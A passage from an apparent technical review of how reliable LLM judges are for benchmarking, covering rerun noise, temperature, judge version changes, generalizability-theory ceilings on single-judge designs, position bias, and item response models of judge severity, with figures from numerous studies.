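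The effect of a prompt change may also not carry over to another judge. Verma and colleagues found that a structured prompt with a rubric for each criterion brought one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the scoring program than a free-form prompt did. With a different judge grading a different model, the structured prompt brought the judge 3.9 points closer on easy tasks but moved it 0.8 points further away on hard ones.

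### Why rerun studies seem to disagree

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports far more noise than most studies of reruns. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also graded each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. For the grades, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values imply that noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance. With both judges pooled, 44.7% of the variance was within questions. This is higher than either noise share, perhaps because it also includes differences between the judges and between the two answers to a question.

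Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found much less error from rerunning the judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had GPT-4o mini grade 200 outputs ten times on each of several measures, and the 95% interval for the mean grade was only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma and colleagues varied the judge's temperature between 0.3 and 1.0, which changed its average match with the scoring program by at most 0.6 points in one test and 0.25 in another.

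Most of the disagreement comes from whether the papers report noise in single grades or in averages. The noise per grade is similar in *MÖVE* and *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Repeated grades of a single output had an average standard deviation between 0.043 and 0.054 in *MÖVE*, about 5% of the scale, and about 0.6 points in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, or 7% of the scale. Averaging over 200 outputs divides the *MÖVE* figure by √200, which gives an interval about 0.014 wide, in the middle of the reported range. Averaging over 1,000 answers would likewise reduce the standard deviation in *The Coin Flip Judge?* to only 0.02 points. The *AgentJudgeBench* figures are averages over thousands of records, and they compare temperatures rather than unchanged reruns. They are good evidence that the mean is stable, but they don't show how many single grades changed.

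Averaging reduces rerun error less on small tests. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), each judge model ran three times at temperature zero on the same 100 records of agents operating a phone. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model.

An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the graded answers vary in quality, because it is the ratio of the variance between items to the total variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately used pairs of good answers, with average grades of 9.3 and 9.4. The variance between questions was only about 0.44, compared with 0.36 within them. If the answers' quality had a standard deviation of 2 points instead, the same noise would give a coefficient of 4/(4 + 0.36), or 0.92. *ReFigBench* (2026) used a more ordinary set of outputs, 10,000 attempts by AI agents to rebuild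 scientific figures as editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored each attempt three times, and the coefficients were between 0.78 and 0.89.

Close comparisons produce more flips for the same reason. In Yorke's default setup, 43.4% of the prompts with an exactly even verdict changed outcome on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest verdicts. Ayyagari's ten models differed more in ability, and their disagreement rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and benchmark. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combined two verdicts, so a change in either could change the outcome.

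The studies also define a flip differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts verdicts that go against the majority, while Ayyagari and Yorke count disagreements between pairs of runs. A judge that prefers the same answer nine times out of ten has a flip rate of 10% by the majority definition and 18% by the pairwise one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also randomized the order of the two answers between trials, so position bias may account for some of its flips.

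Rerunning the judge is most useful when someone will act on single verdicts, for example to label training data. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. The majority vote of three verdicts matched it about 90% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

### Temperature zero

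Lowering the judge's temperature removes much of the rerun noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, although the mean scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

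Setting the temperature to zero often leaves some noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and verdicts on one question still split evenly. Dalerci and colleagues saw their judge's grades vary even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Ayyagari tested judges only at temperature zero, on a single cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed almost none of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Sonnet's top three models on Arena-Hard differed between the two runs in more than half of the pairs compared.

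Hosted judges probably vary at temperature zero because of the way providers run large models. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Ayyagari offers this as a hypothesis and did not test it. An earlier study cited by Yorke gives it some support, because judges that the researchers ran on their own machines did not vary at all at temperature zero. Stored responses can make a hosted judge look more repeatable than it is.

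Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. As with the answering model, a verdict that the judge would otherwise give 60% of the time can become certain at temperature zero, so reruns no longer reveal the uncertainty. The average grade may hardly change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the rerun variance, depending on the judge. But for all 11 judges tested at both temperature zero and 0.7, the mean grade differed by at most 9 points.

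### Hosted judges change version

Sunkavalli also measured what happens when a newer model replaces the judge. In all five replacements tested, the mean grade of the same 977 essays moved by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Change in mean grade (0–1,000 scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
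| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Rerun noise is tiny by comparison. Its standard deviation was about 43 points for a single essay, or 1.4 points for the mean of 977 essays. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups could easily have mistaken the 133-point drop for worse writing. Ayyagari found that Sonnet 4.6 also graded chatbot answers more strictly, with a mean of 7.64 out of 10 compared with 8.33 for Sonnet 4.5. The two versions disagreed on which model was better in about 5 of 45 pairs.

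An evaluator can avoid an unnoticed change by requesting a dated version of the judge instead of a general name that the provider may later assign to a new model. Using a general name does not always lead to such a change. Yorke repeated the default setup in August under the same undated name as in May, and the score moved by 0.10 points while 20.0% of outcomes changed, similar to the differences between reruns on a single day. A provider may also withdraw a fixed version, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study, after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade a second set in English.

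Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of anchor essays and having each new version grade them. Because both versions grade the same essays, differences in essay quality cancel, and a small set is enough to detect a large shift. With 20 essays, a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts in the table. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The evaluator should save the old version's grades before that version is withdrawn. If humans have also graded the anchors, the evaluator can use their grades to correct the new version's average. With 100 human-graded anchors, the correction removed the false 133-point drop on average and left an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

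## How the choice of judge limits what a benchmark can resolve

Changing the judge, like changing its prompt, can raise some models' scores and lower others'. The ranking then depends on which judge the evaluator chose, and adding test questions does not reduce this error.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and then had the same five models grade all the answers from 1 to 10. The average grades were:

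| Model graded | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini gave grades 1.4 points higher than GPT did on average, but this difference doesn't affect comparisons between models when one judge grades them all. Qwen favoured its own answers, which does affect those comparisons. It ranked itself joint first, while the other four judges all ranked it last. Of those four, two ranked Gemini first, one ranked GPT first and one ranked Claude first.

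### Separating severity from favouritism

Generalizability theory is the standard way to separate these two kinds of disagreement. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an example in which students write essays on several prompts and several raters score them. The students are the object of measurement, whose differences the test should reveal, and the prompts and raters are facets. An observed score is a sample from all the scores a student could have received with other prompts and raters. Researchers use the theory to measure how well that sample represents the student's average over all of them.

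Studies of automated grading often keep the student as the object. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, did so when they compared seven AI raters with two human raters of Chinese essays. For a benchmark, Anand makes the system the object, where a system is a model together with its prompt configuration. The items, judges and runs are the facets. A single grade is then the sum of

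overall mean + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + (system × item × judge) + rerun noise.

The judge term is how severely a judge grades all systems, and the system × judge term, or interaction, is how much more severely or generously it grades one of them. In the table above, Qwen's answers averaged 7.13 over the five judges, and Qwen as a judge graded 0.26 below the overall average, so without any interaction it would have given its own answers 6.87. It gave them 8.02, and the extra 1.15 points are the interaction. Repeating this for all 25 averages shows that the two terms contribute about equally to the differences between judges.

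When two systems answer the same items for the same judges, subtracting one score from the other removes every term that does not involve the system. The variance that remains around each system's true score is the relative error variance. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, it is

σ²(δ) = σ²(system × item)/n_i + σ²(system × judge)/n_j + σ²(system × item × judge)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(rerun)/(n_i n_j n_r).

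The generalizability coefficient compares this error with the real variance between systems:

coefficient = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(δ)].

It runs from 0, when the ranking is all noise, to 1, when another sample of items and judges would give the same scores up to a constant shift. By convention, 0.8 is good enough for most uses. The same error variance gives the minimum detectable difference between two systems,

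minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)),

where the 2 appears because both scores contain error. An observed gap of this size is just significant. As with Wang's thresholds, a real gap must be larger to be detected reliably, here about 1.4 times as large for an 80% chance.

### The single-judge ceiling

The number of items divides every term of the relative error variance except σ²(system × judge)/n_j. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the other terms vanish and the coefficient approaches

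σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)].

To illustrate the single-judge ceiling, suppose that grades on a 0–5 scale have a variance of 0.04 for system, 0.02 for system-by-judge, 0.6 for system-by-item and 0.6 for the residual, which combines the three-way interaction with rerun noise.

| Design | Judge calls per system | Relative error variance | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
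|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 30 items | 30 | 0.0600 | 0.40 | 0.68 points |
| One judge, 300 items | 300 | 0.0240 | 0.625 | 0.43 points |
| One judge, 1,500 items | 1,500 | 0.0208 | 0.66 | 0.40 points |
| One judge, unlimited items | unlimited | 0.0200 | 0.667 | 0.39 points |
| Five judges, 30 items | 150 | 0.0280 | 0.59 | 0.46 points |
| Five judges, 300 items | 1,500 | 0.0064 | 0.86 | 0.22 points |

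The system-by-judge variance is only a thirtieth of the system-by-item variance, but with one judge it soon accounts for nearly all of the error as items are added. Increasing the items from 300 to 1,500 with one judge raises the coefficient from 0.625 to 0.66. Using the same 1,500 calls to have five judges score 300 items raises it to 0.86.

The algebra predates Anand, whose contribution was to measure how low the ceiling is on judged benchmarks. In one of Brennan's exercises, two raters grade essays on three prompts and the coefficient is 0.74. An older formula that lumps all the error together predicts 0.85 with six prompts. The correct figure is 0.82, because adding prompts does not reduce the error that comes from raters ranking the students differently.

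A component's share of the variance in single grades can mislead an evaluator about what to fix. Messing had three judges classify 141 answers as safe or unsafe, and the item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the total variance. The judges mostly agreed on the overall safety rate but disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Adding items averages out this disagreement, and doubling the items was the most effective change in Messing's projections. Messing pooled the answers of all four tested models as items, so the analysis does not show whether a judge favoured one of the models.

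### Ceilings measured on four question sets

Anand estimated the components from about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges graded the answers three times on a 0–5 scale with one general rubric. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 (a set of 805 user instructions). Anand built a fourth set by selecting questions on which a few pilot systems received very different grades, and tested it on a slightly different group of systems.

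Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind typically used in published work, and a duplicate of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. Anand included these three to study differences between judges and regards the result for the six as the main result.

| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
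|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three runs. Any panel of judges that disagree about systems produces a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges the evaluator would accept. No question set reaches 0.8 with all nine judges, while three do with the six current judges. Anand's conclusion that a single current judge cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items is too strong, because the estimate falls short by only 0.002 and its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The Arena-Hard figures are also uncertain because they are based on only 17 questions.

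As a rough check, applying the formula to Zhu and colleagues' 25 averages gives an MT-Bench ceiling of just under 0.6. This is close to Anand's figure for nine judges, but five models and five judges are too few for the match to be strong evidence.

The ceiling also depends on which systems are tested, because the coefficient is a ratio. Over half of the system variance on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations rather than the models. When Anand treated the model alone as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Similarly, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a simulation in which the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%, yet a related coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the graded answers differed in quality.

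The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem because it leaves out the system variance. If the system variance in the worked example were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the ceiling would fall from 0.667 to 0.33, but the minimum detectable difference would stay the same. It is also easier to estimate, as Anand's intervals for it extended about 7% to either side, compared with more than 100% for the system variance. With 30 items, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points, depending on the question set. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points, so one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

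Some question sets spread the systems over more of the scale than others, so these thresholds are not a fair way to rank the sets. The screened questions had the largest threshold in points but the second smallest relative to the spread of the systems. Screening raised the system variance to about ten times that of MT-Bench. It also raised the interactions, because questions that separate systems sharply tend to rank them in different orders.

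### A better rubric can beat more judges

Anand's general rubric was not the one MT-Bench users normally apply. The benchmark has its own judge prompt, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand graded MT-Bench questions both ways and compared the results for the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges that had complete data under both protocols. The native protocol raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for 0.8 from 18 to 3, with no increase in the number of calls. (This 0.798 matches the figure for six judges under the general rubric only by coincidence.)

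Most of the gain came from a wider spread of scores. The systems' share of the total variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, while the minimum detectable difference, converted to the 0–5 scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points. Because the prompt, scale and reference answers changed together, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

Under the native protocol, the number of items needed with only one judge also rises steeply near the ceiling. To reach a coefficient of 0.75, an evaluator could use two judges on 30 items or one judge on 77. Reaching 0.78 would take three judges on 30 items or one judge on 209. At 0.80, the number of items for one judge is meaningless, because Anand's full data gave 860 and the matched data gave no number.

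### Pairwise judging and position bias

Pairwise verdicts changed the ceiling more than any rubric did. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, running each comparison in both orders. For the 11 systems and 19 questions with complete data, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Removing the oldest models, which were easy to tell from the rest, lowered it only to between 0.954 and 0.974. LLM judges therefore do not always have low ceilings, which are a problem of grading single answers against a rubric, especially a general one.

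Even with a ceiling of 0.986, one judge cannot detect small differences. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, so the judges' disagreements were small by comparison. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 9.2 percentage points with one judge and unlimited questions. With all 805 AlpacaEval questions, Anand estimates it at 9.8 points. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was smaller, at 7.0 points.

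On these figures, almost 90% of the error at 805 questions comes from the choice of judge, so more questions would hardly help, whereas a second judge would lower the threshold to 7.1 points. Anand's explanation is instead that 7 points is a small effect to measure on a few hundred questions. The variance estimate is rough, since Anand's other fits, which use one order at a time or leave out the oldest models, imply limits between 5 and 13 points.

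Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. The same system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied from system to system, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it does not fully cancel when comparing two systems that both appeared first against the baseline. An evaluator who uses only one order could therefore mistake position bias for a difference in quality.

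*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a reliability coefficient cannot reveal this bias because a judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly consistent. Swapping the answers exposes the bias because the judge then picks the other answer, and averaging over the two orders removes the average advantage of being first.

### Dividing a fixed number of judge calls

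Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget of calls when every judge grades every answer. For MT-Bench with the general rubric, the best split of 120 calls per system was 30 items and four judges. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items and ten judges. One run per judge was best at every budget, because adding an item or a judge reduces other errors as well as rerun noise.

Zhu and colleagues assign judges in rotation, so that each judge makes an equal share of the calls and no answer needs a grade from every judge. In the worked example, dividing 300 items among five judges would take only 300 calls per system and give a coefficient of 0.83, compared with 0.625 for one judge making the same number of calls. When two systems are compared, the same judge must grade both systems' answers to a given item.

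Zhu and colleagues tested the rotation on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question. They counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the one that the full panel chose on all the data:

| Use of the five calls | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51% of trials |
| A randomly chosen judge grades each of five answers | 33% |
| Five judges grade the same answer | 27% |
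| Five judges in rotation grade five answers | 20% |

On MindEval, a test of mental health support conversations, using a single judge produced a different winner than the full panel did in 20% of trials. All three designs with several judges always agreed with the full panel on the winner.

Extra judges help only if they differ from each other. Anand's duplicate judge was the same model from another provider, and the variance of its disagreement with the original was only 1.4% to 5.0% of that between different current models. In a separate test of five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them.

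Rerun noise still has to be measured at least once, and each rerun must get a new response from the judge. In Anand's study, the gateway that passed requests to the models stored each response and returned the stored copy when the same request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeated grades were exact copies, so the rerun variance came out as zero. Anand discovered the caching from the response identifiers in the logs. An evaluator who does not log these identifiers could easily report zero variance by mistake.

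### Published gains against the measured thresholds

Anand then compared the thresholds with the improvements that papers report. Of 312 papers coded from the audit's pool of 628, 227 used a judge to compare systems, and these yielded 157 usable gains. Sixty of the gains were on grading scales that Anand could convert to 0–5, and their median was 0.28 points, below the threshold for every question set. Seventeen of those 60 were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the MT-Bench threshold, which was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with the full 80. Of the 53 win-rate gains, 37 were below the pairwise threshold for one judge.

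A gain below the threshold may be real, but the test cannot distinguish it from noise. The thresholds are approximate. Anand calculated the pointwise thresholds using all nine judges, including the weak one, and the general rubric, so they are probably too high for a current judge and a benchmark's own rubric. The MT-Bench comparison is the closest match because most of the other pointwise gains came from tests that Anand did not measure.

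Many papers give readers too little information to do this calculation. Of the 227 papers, 91% named the judge model and 70% gave the number of items, but only 64% did both. About 39% specified the judge's version, 20% said whether the evaluation was repeated, and 16% controlled the order of the answers. A language model coded the papers, and a person checked 30 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely on whether papers mentioned repetition, but the person counted many more papers as specifying a version.

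### One named judge or any reasonable judge

The single-judge ceiling applies only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges too. Suppose a leaderboard defines its score as the grade from one dated version of one judge with one prompt. Replacing the judge would change the score's definition, so the judge is a fixed facet, and its preferences are part of what the score measures.

Treating the judge as fixed moves the system-by-judge variance from the error to the real differences between systems. Brennan does the same with essay prompts, and treating the three prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. In the worked example with one judge and 300 items, the coefficient rises from 0.625 to 0.94, and the minimum detectable difference falls from 0.43 to 0.18 points. The higher coefficients describe how well the test separates systems by this judge's standards.

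An evaluator with only one judge gets the 0.94 whatever claim they intend to make. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. When a single automated engine grades every essay, the data cannot separate a good student from a student whose style suits the engine. The analysis understates the error and overstates the coefficient, and correcting this requires data from at least two engines, not a larger sample or a repeat of the study. Brennan adds that an engine's owner may care only about that engine, while a user may reasonably ask how any such engine would perform.

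Messing argues for treating judge models as fixed because there is no meaningful population of judges to sample from. Anand's six judges, which come from two companies, are not a random sample. But readers usually take "system A is better than system B" to mean more than "one particular judge prefers A". They would want to know if another reasonable judge would reverse the order, even if nobody can define the population of reasonable judges exactly. Messing therefore recommends reporting how much the result changes with the judge.

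A judge also counts as fixed only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the scores. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best result. The reported score was 0.26 points too high on average on a 1–5 scale, mostly because judges differed in severity. Averaging over three judges reduced the inflation by 30%, but averaging over eight prompts with one judge reduced it by only 12%.

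Treating the judge as fixed would make some of the published MT-Bench gains detectable. Based on Anand's variance components, it would lower the detection threshold with 80 items from 0.54 to about 0.25 points. The median of the 17 gains is 0.17, so at least half would still be too small to detect.

An evaluator can also define the target as the average over a fixed panel. If the panel has N judges and the evaluator uses K of them, chosen at random, Zhu and colleagues give the error from the choice as

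[σ²(judge)/K] × (N − K)/(N − 1).

Here σ²(judge) is the variance, across the judges in the panel, of the average grade each gives one system, so it includes both severity and favouritism. The error is zero when the evaluator uses the whole panel. Any bias that all the judges share becomes part of the target.

### Judges that agree can share a bias

A high coefficient means that the judges would give similar results again, but those results could contain the same mistakes. If five judges each passed 66% of a model's answers when people would pass 60%, averaging their pass rates would not reduce the 6-point bias.

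Anand tested how closely the consistency of judges' scores is related to their correctness on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries graded by three experts. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised the consistency coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving before the largest designs. In every design, the judges' top three included 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19% for a random choice. The judges were also more consistent than the experts. Their system-specific disagreement, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.34 for the experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

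## Treating the judge as a rater with measurable severity and reliability

Variance components measure how much judges disagree, but they don't adjust a grade for the judge that gave it. For decades, educational researchers have used item response models to make this adjustment for human raters. These models assume each grade depends on both the output's quality and the rater's habits, and estimate both from the same grades.

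### Quality, severity and thresholds

In a rater model, every output has a latent quality θ, a number that nobody observes directly. Every judge has a severity α, which is higher for stricter judges, and every step up the grading scale has a threshold τ. The many-facet Rasch model combines them as

log [ P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1) ] = θ − α − τₖ.

The left side is the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring grades rather than the lower, so quality, severity and thresholds are all measured in logits. If a rubric has several criteria, the model includes another term for how hard it is to get a high grade on each.

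For example, a lenient judge with a severity of 0 and a strict judge with a severity of 1 might score two outputs on a scale from 1 to 3 with thresholds of −1 and 1. Output A has a quality of 1 and output B has a quality of 0.

| Output and judge | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient judge | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.4 |
| A, strict judge | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |
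| B, lenient judge | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |
| B, strict judge | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.6 |

If the strict judge graded only A and the lenient judge graded only B, the two outputs would look equally good. The grades depend only on quality minus severity, θ − α, so the model can separate the two only if the judges grade some of the same outputs.

The Rasch model assumes that all judges separate good outputs from bad ones equally sharply. The graded response model drops that assumption:

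P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ))).

Here a is the judge's discrimination and bₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving grade k or higher. A strict judge has high values of b. If b is 0.5 for the top grade, a judge with a discrimination of 2 gives that grade to A 73% of the time and to B 27% of the time. For a judge with a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same idea to pairwise verdicts and derives confidence intervals for the models' quality and the judges' reliability.

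The thresholds can also reveal a badly designed scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question survey on hate speech. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so some middle options were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed closely on most questions, so an agreement statistic alone would not have shown the problem.

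### From grades to an interval

Suppose the lenient judge gives a new output a 3 and the strict judge gives it a 2. Before seeing the grades, the evaluator assumes that the output's quality, θ, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of each grade at every possible θ. The resulting posterior distribution has a mean of 0.8. With only two grades, its middle 95%, the credible interval, is still wide, running from about −0.7 to 2.3.

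A real analysis must estimate the severities and thresholds too. Software draws thousands of complete sets of parameter values, with more plausible sets drawn more often. For each set, the evaluator averages the qualities of all the outputs from one model. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval for the model's mean quality on this test. An interval for its mean quality on all such questions instead uses the mean of the population from which the outputs came, which is another parameter of the statistical model. To express either interval in points on the original scale, the evaluator simulates grades from each set.

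The interval's width depends heavily on where the evaluator puts the zero of the scale, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves the grades unchanged. If the two judges in the example graded 1,000 outputs and their severities were known, the population interval would be about ±0.1 logits and would describe quality by these two judges' standards. If the judges were a random draw from a population whose severities had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would be about ±0.7 logits, however many outputs they graded. The error from the judges' severities cancels in the difference between two models' scores when the same judges grade both models and are equally severe towards both.

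The model also assumes that severity is constant and that, given an output's quality, the judges' errors are independent. Real judges break both assumptions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the survey questions, four of their nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring options, with the odds falling by a factor of up to 1.84. Judges also share mistakes, and the model then treats their agreement as independent evidence about quality and gives an interval that is too narrow.

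For this reason, latent quality may not be the quality people would recognise. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes its model's latent variable as the judge panel's consensus, not correctness. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 1,600 summaries from SummEval by fitting one Rasch model to the grades of 17 small open-weight judges and another to human grades. The judges' quality estimates had a reliability of 0.948, so very little of their variation was measurement error, but their correlation with the human estimates was only 0.37. With only the seven largest judges and the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. A posterior based on the judges' grades alone would be narrow in both cases.

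### Seven judges under reworded prompts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the graded response model to test judges in two phases in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They ran seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, chatbot answers, dialogue and generated images. Each judge graded every output with the original prompt and three slightly altered versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They fitted one θ per output across the four prompt versions, but separate discrimination and thresholds for each version.

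The first phase needs no human labels and produces two measures. To calculate prompt variation, C_V, Choi and colleagues group the outputs that received the same grade under one version of the prompt and measure how much their estimated qualities vary. They average this variance over the grades, repeat the calculation for each version, and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. A value below 0.1 counts as acceptable. The other measure, marginal reliability, is

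ρ = Var(θ̂) / [Var(θ̂) + mean posterior variance],

where θ̂ is the posterior mean for each output. It is the share of variance that comes from differences between outputs instead of uncertainty about them, and 0.7 is the minimum.

No judge met both thresholds on every criterion. On SummEval, GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency but had a C_V of 0.29 for coherence. GPT-4o mini had a C_V of 0.92 for consistency. When grading whether a dialogue response was understandable, all seven judges had reliability below 0.7, ranging from 0.34 to 0.53. More detailed instructions generally lowered C_V, while a finer scale raised reliability. For naturalness, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale.

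The average grade can change even when C_V is low. If a reworded prompt lowered every grade by one point, the same outputs would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero. The shift would appear only in the thresholds, so an evaluator who reports mean grades should also check the thresholds.

The second phase uses two measures to compare the judges with people. The first is the gap in latent quality between the outputs with the highest and lowest grades, divided by the same gap for human graders. This ratio was above 1 for almost every judge and task. The second is the distance between the judge's distribution of quality estimates and the human distribution. This distance doesn't depend on which output received which estimate, so a judge that randomly shuffled the human grades among the outputs could still score well.

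Choi and colleagues therefore also looked at how latent quality changed with the human grade. For summary coherence, it rose steadily for every judge, which suggests that the judges measured much the same thing as people did, but on a different scale. For one of the image tasks, it sometimes levelled off or fell, and the judges' image grades barely correlated with human grades. Yet the image judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. Mistakes that a judge repeats under all four prompts become part of θ, so they do not lower ρ.

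### Severity and halo in essay grading

Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading, the source of the version changes described earlier, tests severity more directly. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. The 12 judges graded every Portuguese essay three times, and Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model with the human score as the zero point for severity. The table shows four of the judges, with severity converted to points on the 0–1,000 scale.

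| Judge | Mean difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error, average of three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge differed by 219 points, but all 12 correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because subtracting the same number of points from every grade leaves it unchanged. On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the LLM judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

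Repeated grading made the scores more consistent but did not make them accurate. Nine judges reached a consistency coefficient of 0.8 with one grade per essay, and the other three needed two. Averaging three grades would cut typical rerun noise from 43 points to 25, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's averages still missed the human score by 243 points. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Subtracting the judge's average severity would reduce the error to about 153 points, part of which comes from noise in the human scores.

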